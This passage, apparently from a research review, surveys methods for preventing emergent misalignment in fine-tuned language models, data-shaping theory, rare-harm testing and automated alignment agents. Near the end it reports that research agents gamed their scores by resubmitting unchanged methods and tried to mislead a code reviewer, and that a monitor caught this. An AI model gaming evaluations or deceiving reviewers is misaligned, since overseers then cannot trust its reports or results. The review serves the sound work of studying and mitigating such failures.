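Principal component analysis can propose some candidate directions, and a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time, can propose many more. But a person still has to decide which candidates represent the unwanted concept. This decision is similar to choosing descriptors in quality-diversity search, and mistakes have similar effects. If nobody selects a harmful concept, the model can still use it, and removing a useful concept may hinder learning.

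Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In a wider comparison by Riché and colleagues, CAFT performed worse on average than inoculation prompting and preventative steering.

In their own test, Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, rather than searching through candidates. The direction was the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction left them at 4.4%, so the choice of direction mattered. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code responses, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. These figures come from one training run for each method. Calculating the direction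 first required a model that already gave misaligned answers.

In a related intervention, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of the misalignment direction from the activations while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, while subtracting random directions left them at or below the starting level. Training probably strengthened the trait to make up for the subtraction. If a task favours an activation of 3 along some direction and the researchers subtract 4, the model can learn to produce 7. Projection doesn't reward this kind of compensation, so the result is only indirect evidence against CAFT. But it does show that a penalty or intervention aimed at the right concept can have the opposite of its intended effect.

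### Blocking chosen features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) combines a search for internal features with a penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first trained a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 44 prompts about general safety, they looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed between the misaligned model and the original. They kept the features that could cause misaligned answers when used to steer the original model, and that reduced such answers when used to steer the misaligned model in the opposite direction.

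They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model. For each feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z_θ − z₀)²,

where z_θ is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original. The penalty applies only when the feature becomes stronger, so the model can weaken it freely. Features that fall with misalignment have the opposite penalty.

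Features found using bad financial advice also worked in other domains. Across six domains, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task of giving bad advice fell by about 4%.

With much longer training, however, misalignment came back despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had started using other features or layers with a similar function. In the linear model, named constraints likewise leave every other free direction open, and more training gives the model more time to find one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest constraining more features and several layers, which partly restored the penalty's effect.

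A fully generic penalty would not rely on a list that solutions could evade. Drake and Eberstadt penalized any change to the parameters, using λ|θ − θ₀|², where θ₀ is the starting point, during full fine-tuning on insecure code. This fine-tuning produced hardly any broad misalignment even without the penalty. As λ rose, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0%, so the strongest penalty erased the narrow skill. The wanted solution was therefore not well described as a small change to the parameters.

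### What the designers had to know

The methods require different kinds of knowledge before training.

| Method | What its users had to supply |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on other domains or alignment data | Inputs on which behaviour should not change, and a reference model that behaves well on them |
| KL penalty on the training data | A well-behaved reference model |
| LDIFS | A well-behaved reference model |
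| Gradient projection | Examples of good behaviour |
| Persona-vector steering | A name for the trait, and prompts that bring it out |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait that the model can act on |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples of the unwanted trait |
| Random safe examples | A collection of good answers |
| Selected safe examples | Good answers, an aligned model and models that are already misaligned |
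| Concept ablation | The internal directions that represent the concept |
| BLOCK-EM | A misaligned model, and prompts that reveal the misalignment |
| Penalty on parameter changes | A starting model worth staying close to |

These experiments tested methods only on unwanted behaviour that someone had already named. Some did test new subjects. Kaczér and colleagues used models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice to select safe examples for the code dataset, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused features from finance in other domains. But these tests still aimed to prevent the broad misalignment that the researchers had already observed.

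Even for the penalties that require no description of the behaviour, the researchers used one to set the strength. Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for the KL penalty because it cut misalignment by more than 90% while leaving some of the narrow learning intact. Without a measure of misalignment, they could have seen how much learning the penalty prevented but not how much misalignment it prevented.

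A stricter test would have one group choose the penalty, its anchors and its strength, and another group reveal the side effect afterwards. Emergent misalignment came as a surprise, which suggests that this test would be hard to pass with a specific objective. In her talk on emergent misalignment, Anna Soligo described it as not very concerning because it is obvious, and was more concerned about generalisations that are still unknown. A broad KL penalty might limit some of those, but the experiments with French show that it would also limit changes that developers want.

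## Whether better data or oversight can do the work instead

Diversification and secondary objectives both leave the training data unchanged. A developer could instead change the data so that fewer unwanted solutions fit, or accept whatever model training returns and test it. Either approach would be an improvement if it avoided the main difficulties so far, which are that the alternatives are too numerous to list and that somebody has to know which differences between them matter.

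### Alignment as a matter of shaping data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, define AI alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a person wants it to do. Their argument about data runs as follows:

1. Networks that perform equally well on the training data can compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs.
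2. These differences come from a network's internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations it has learned.
3. Patterns in the training data shape that structure.
4. Most alignment methods change the training data, so they shape the structure only indirectly.
5. Anyone who wants to align a model in this way therefore has to understand how data shape structure, and how structure determines behaviour on new inputs.

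The random-seed experiments on ResNet-50 and BERT support the opening claim. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that data shape structure: simple linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data earliest, and small language models learn common word pairs before longer phrases. The claim about alignment methods fits fine-tuning on chosen examples best. It covers training on human preferences only if "data" includes the model's own answers and their scores. It fits a KL penalty or concept ablation less well, since these change the loss or the activations.

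The conclusion also depends on the claim that testing can't replace understanding. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is true because two models can pass the same tests and still differ internally.

### When the best-fitting solution loses

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that even if better data made the intended solution the best fit, training could still return a different one. They rely on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of picking one.

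Suppose that an aligned solution V fits the data slightly better than a simpler, misaligned solution U. After n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the odds are

log [ P(U) / P(V) ] ≈ (λ_V − λ_U) log n − (ℓ_U − ℓ_V) n.

Here ℓ is a solution's average loss per example and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The coefficient is lower when the loss stays nearly flat in more directions around a solution, so that near-optimal models fill more of the space there. The advantage of better fit grows with n, while the advantage of simplicity grows only with log n, so V is favored once n is large enough.

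Bayesian inference may keep favouring the misaligned solution until there is a lot of data. If the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, it does so up to about 9,100 examples. If the examples that separate the two solutions are ten times rarer, the loss gap falls to about 0.001 and the threshold rises to about 117,000. When both solutions fit equally well, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

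Ordinary training may behave like Bayesian inference, although it is a different process. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which transformers trained on a regression task first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the data. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hurt. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect it to hurt in alignment because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, but they do not measure this.

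### Two opposing views

*You Are What You Eat* discusses two objections to its position, one of which is that "Empiricism is Enough". The argument is that developers have built today's models with almost no theory of how structure affects generalisation, so trial and error may be enough for alignment too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of steam engines. Engineers improved the early engines by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The example shows that theory can become necessary when a technology is used beyond familiar conditions, but it doesn't establish that AI is such a case or how much theory would be enough.

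The other objection is that "Understanding is Intractable", so people should focus on safeguards for deployed systems and on policy. In reply, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to the interpretable features that sparse autoencoders have found in large language models. But finding some features is far from being able to predict behaviour. For example, misalignment returned even though BLOCK-EM blocked the features it had identified. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. If it is, and their argument is right, nobody could be confident in a model aligned through its data.

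### Choosing data to select a solution

Wang and Murfet (2026), two of the same researchers, later tried to work backwards from the behaviour they wanted to the data that would produce it. In *Patterning*, they trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting. On the missing strings, a model that checks nesting scores close to 1 and one that counts scores close to 0. Models trained on the original data averaged 0.310.

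Wang and Murfet used trained models of both kinds to estimate how extra weight on each training string would change the complexity of each solution. They then generated more strings of the types that should favour one rule over the other. Both rules give the same label to every added string, so the new data contained no direct evidence for either.

The additions still changed what the models learned. All 100 models retrained on one modified dataset learned the counting solution, with a mean score of 0.004. Another dataset, designed to favour nesting, raised the mean to 0.497. The added strings did this by making the nesting solution simpler, although they were expected to make the counting solution more complex.

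These results show that data can alter a network's inductive bias without settling any disputed case. But the method only helps to select a known solution, because Wang and Murfet needed models of both solutions before they could calculate which strings to add. Anyone who already knows both rules could instead add strings such as "))((" with the correct label.

### What more varied data can add

Teney and colleagues use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a task requires. They argue that the missing information "cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures". One reason is that the right cue depends on the task. A bird classifier should rely on shape more than colour, but a traffic-sign classifier may need colour. If shape and colour always indicate the same label in the photographs, more photographs from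 the same source cannot settle which one matters.

A different kind of data can settle what training leaves open, without listing or constraining alternative solutions. If 95% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 60% in photographs from another, the link between background and label changes while the link between animal and label does not. A counterfactual example, such as the same cow pasted onto sand, changes one feature and keeps the rest. Data that change over time can also help.

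In the linear cow classifier, one correctly labelled cow on sand leaves only the pure animal model. Each further independent example removes one free direction, just as a named constraint does. Adding examples therefore takes far less work than listing the solutions, but no less than naming constraints.

A model that can combine cues in any way needs more labels, because without assumptions about the rule, each combination needs its own label.

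Someone also has to make sure the right feature varies in the data. Collectors can do this without naming the feature by gathering data from many places, and very large datasets tend to be more varied because they also draw on many places. Teney and colleagues' claim does not rule out this benefit of scale, but the benefit is not guaranteed, since pretraining on far more images did not remove the differences between D'Amour and colleagues' models.

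### Data and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers is a good test of how well developers can control what it learns from data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, first asked whether changing the training procedure, but not the data, could avoid broad misalignment. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes during a run.

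The 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* included smooth declines, restarts and repeated cycles. The researchers looked for runs that beat another run on both training loss and alignment score. With 24 evaluation questions, the largest alignment advantage was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. In general, the better a run fitted the financial advice, the more misaligned the model became.

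Soligo and colleagues found a narrow solution for similar data by using a KL penalty. The schedules did not reach one, much as new random seeds rarely lead an image classifier to use a different cue. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and one dataset, with low-rank adapters only.

They also built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public website, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the lowest-voted. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted answers also caused some. Removing bad answers from a narrow dataset may therefore not be enough to keep a model's general behaviour unchanged.

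To see how far the effects of training spread, Zhang and colleagues then recorded the model's activations on each prompt before and after fine-tuning. The main directions of change on the training prompts also accounted for most of the change on the evaluation prompts. In the middle layer they studied, the more an evaluation prompt's activations resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly they changed. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions.

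A developer might one day use such measurements to predict where a dataset will have side effects. For now, the predictions cover only prompts someone thought to include. Zhang and colleagues also fitted their prediction formula to scores from models that were already misaligned.

The form of the data can matter as much as the content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment fell sharply when the researchers rewrote requests for advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, without changing the content. A reviewer who checked only the content would have had no reason to expect this. The paper also reports that a repair may not transfer between datasets. Removing the misalignment direction found in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made the medical model more misaligned. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its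 misalignment.

### Testing the one model that training returned

Oversight has a great advantage over enumeration because it only has to examine the model that training produced, not every model it might have produced. A tester who sees a classifier label a desert cow as a camel can tell that it is wrong without knowing how many other classifiers fit the photographs or why training returned this one. The number of tests does not depend on the number of parameters or the size of the near-optimal set.

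It depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of inputs, and that the tester draws n inputs at random from those the model will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the true failure rate may be much lower or even zero.

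| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in a thousand | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A million tests without a failure would still be compatible with some 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and people already send language models billions of queries a day. Such a test record would be excellent evidence for the reliability of a program that sorts photographs, but poor evidence for that of a system in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

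The rule also applies only to inputs like those tested, so testing a model on a million photographs of cows on grass would put no limit on its error rate for cows in deserts. Stress tests can cover other kinds of input, but only those that somebody thinks to try. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure, which people cannot do in cases like the concealed theft from a vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

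A language model can answer the same prompt safely on one occasion and harmfully on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

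Drawing thousands of answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, draw answers from that version, and correct for the change:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [ p(x) / q(x) ] h(x).

Here k is the number of answers, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe model gives it half the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 0.0002, which gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

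In their experiments, this method measured rare harms with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But it only works for harms that somebody has already described, because the researchers need examples of the harm to build the unsafe version and a program that recognises the harm to calculate h(x).

Ordinary rephrasing of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues used the statistics of extreme events to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested, and they report that the predictions were accurate. Such predictions still depend on future requests resembling the tested ones.

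### AI agents that repair named failures

Language models can write tests, judge answers and propose repairs, so they could extend oversight well beyond what people have time for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term "scalable oversight" for research on aligning models smarter than people. Anthropic also reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced several known failures, including political bias and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), with little human involvement.

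The broadest test so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to repair in small language models, including deception, jailbreaks, hallucination and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and on each one it measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

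share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Before the search began, Chen and colleagues defined each of the ten failures as a particular behaviour, such as "caving to a user's stated belief", and chose and checked the benchmarks. They told each agent which behaviour to fix and which benchmarks would measure it, but not what the test questions were. They also picked models that clearly showed the failure and had room to improve.

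Under these conditions, the agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. On all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated auditor that invents new situations to provoke the behaviour, but each audit still looked for the same named failure.

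The variety of benchmarks mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked towards only one. This agrees with Teney and colleagues' point about varied data.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures the researchers submitted ideas for. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

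Whether a check catches a side effect depends on what people choose to measure and how precisely. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but instruction-following still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods in these cases passed because the check's samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

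In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is evidence that a small amount of well-chosen data can greatly reduce known failures. However, the experiment used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the result, and it covered only the ten failures.

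The agents themselves needed supervision, since a monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and a few tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to forecast new failures from those of earlier models, and turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. The forecasting would have to come before the repairs, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

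### Which limits remain

Data and oversight both make the large number of possible solutions easier to handle. One well-chosen example counts against every solution that gets it wrong, and a tester has only one model to examine. AI agents also make it much easier to find a repair once somebody has identified the failure and built a way to measure it.

Even with better data or oversight, people still need to know where solutions differ. Developers have to include the relevant variation in the training data, and testers have to include it in the tests. Tests sampled at random from real use are a partial exception, because they can expose a common failure that nobody predicted, as long as somebody recognises it. They help little with rare failures or with conditions that have not yet occurred. If people judge a case wrongly, their error enters both the training labels and the test results.

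Retraining a model to repair a failure also brings back part of the original problem, because it produces a different model from the near-optimal set. The earlier test results therefore no longer apply to the model in use.

Repeated attempts also weaken the tests. Suppose a developer trains 150 models that each fail on 0.5% of inputs, and accepts the first to pass 1,000 random tests. Each model has a 0.7% chance of passing, but there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3% for a model whose true failure rate is 0.5%. To avoid this, the developer needs tests that were not used in training or selection, and a new set after every round of repairs.
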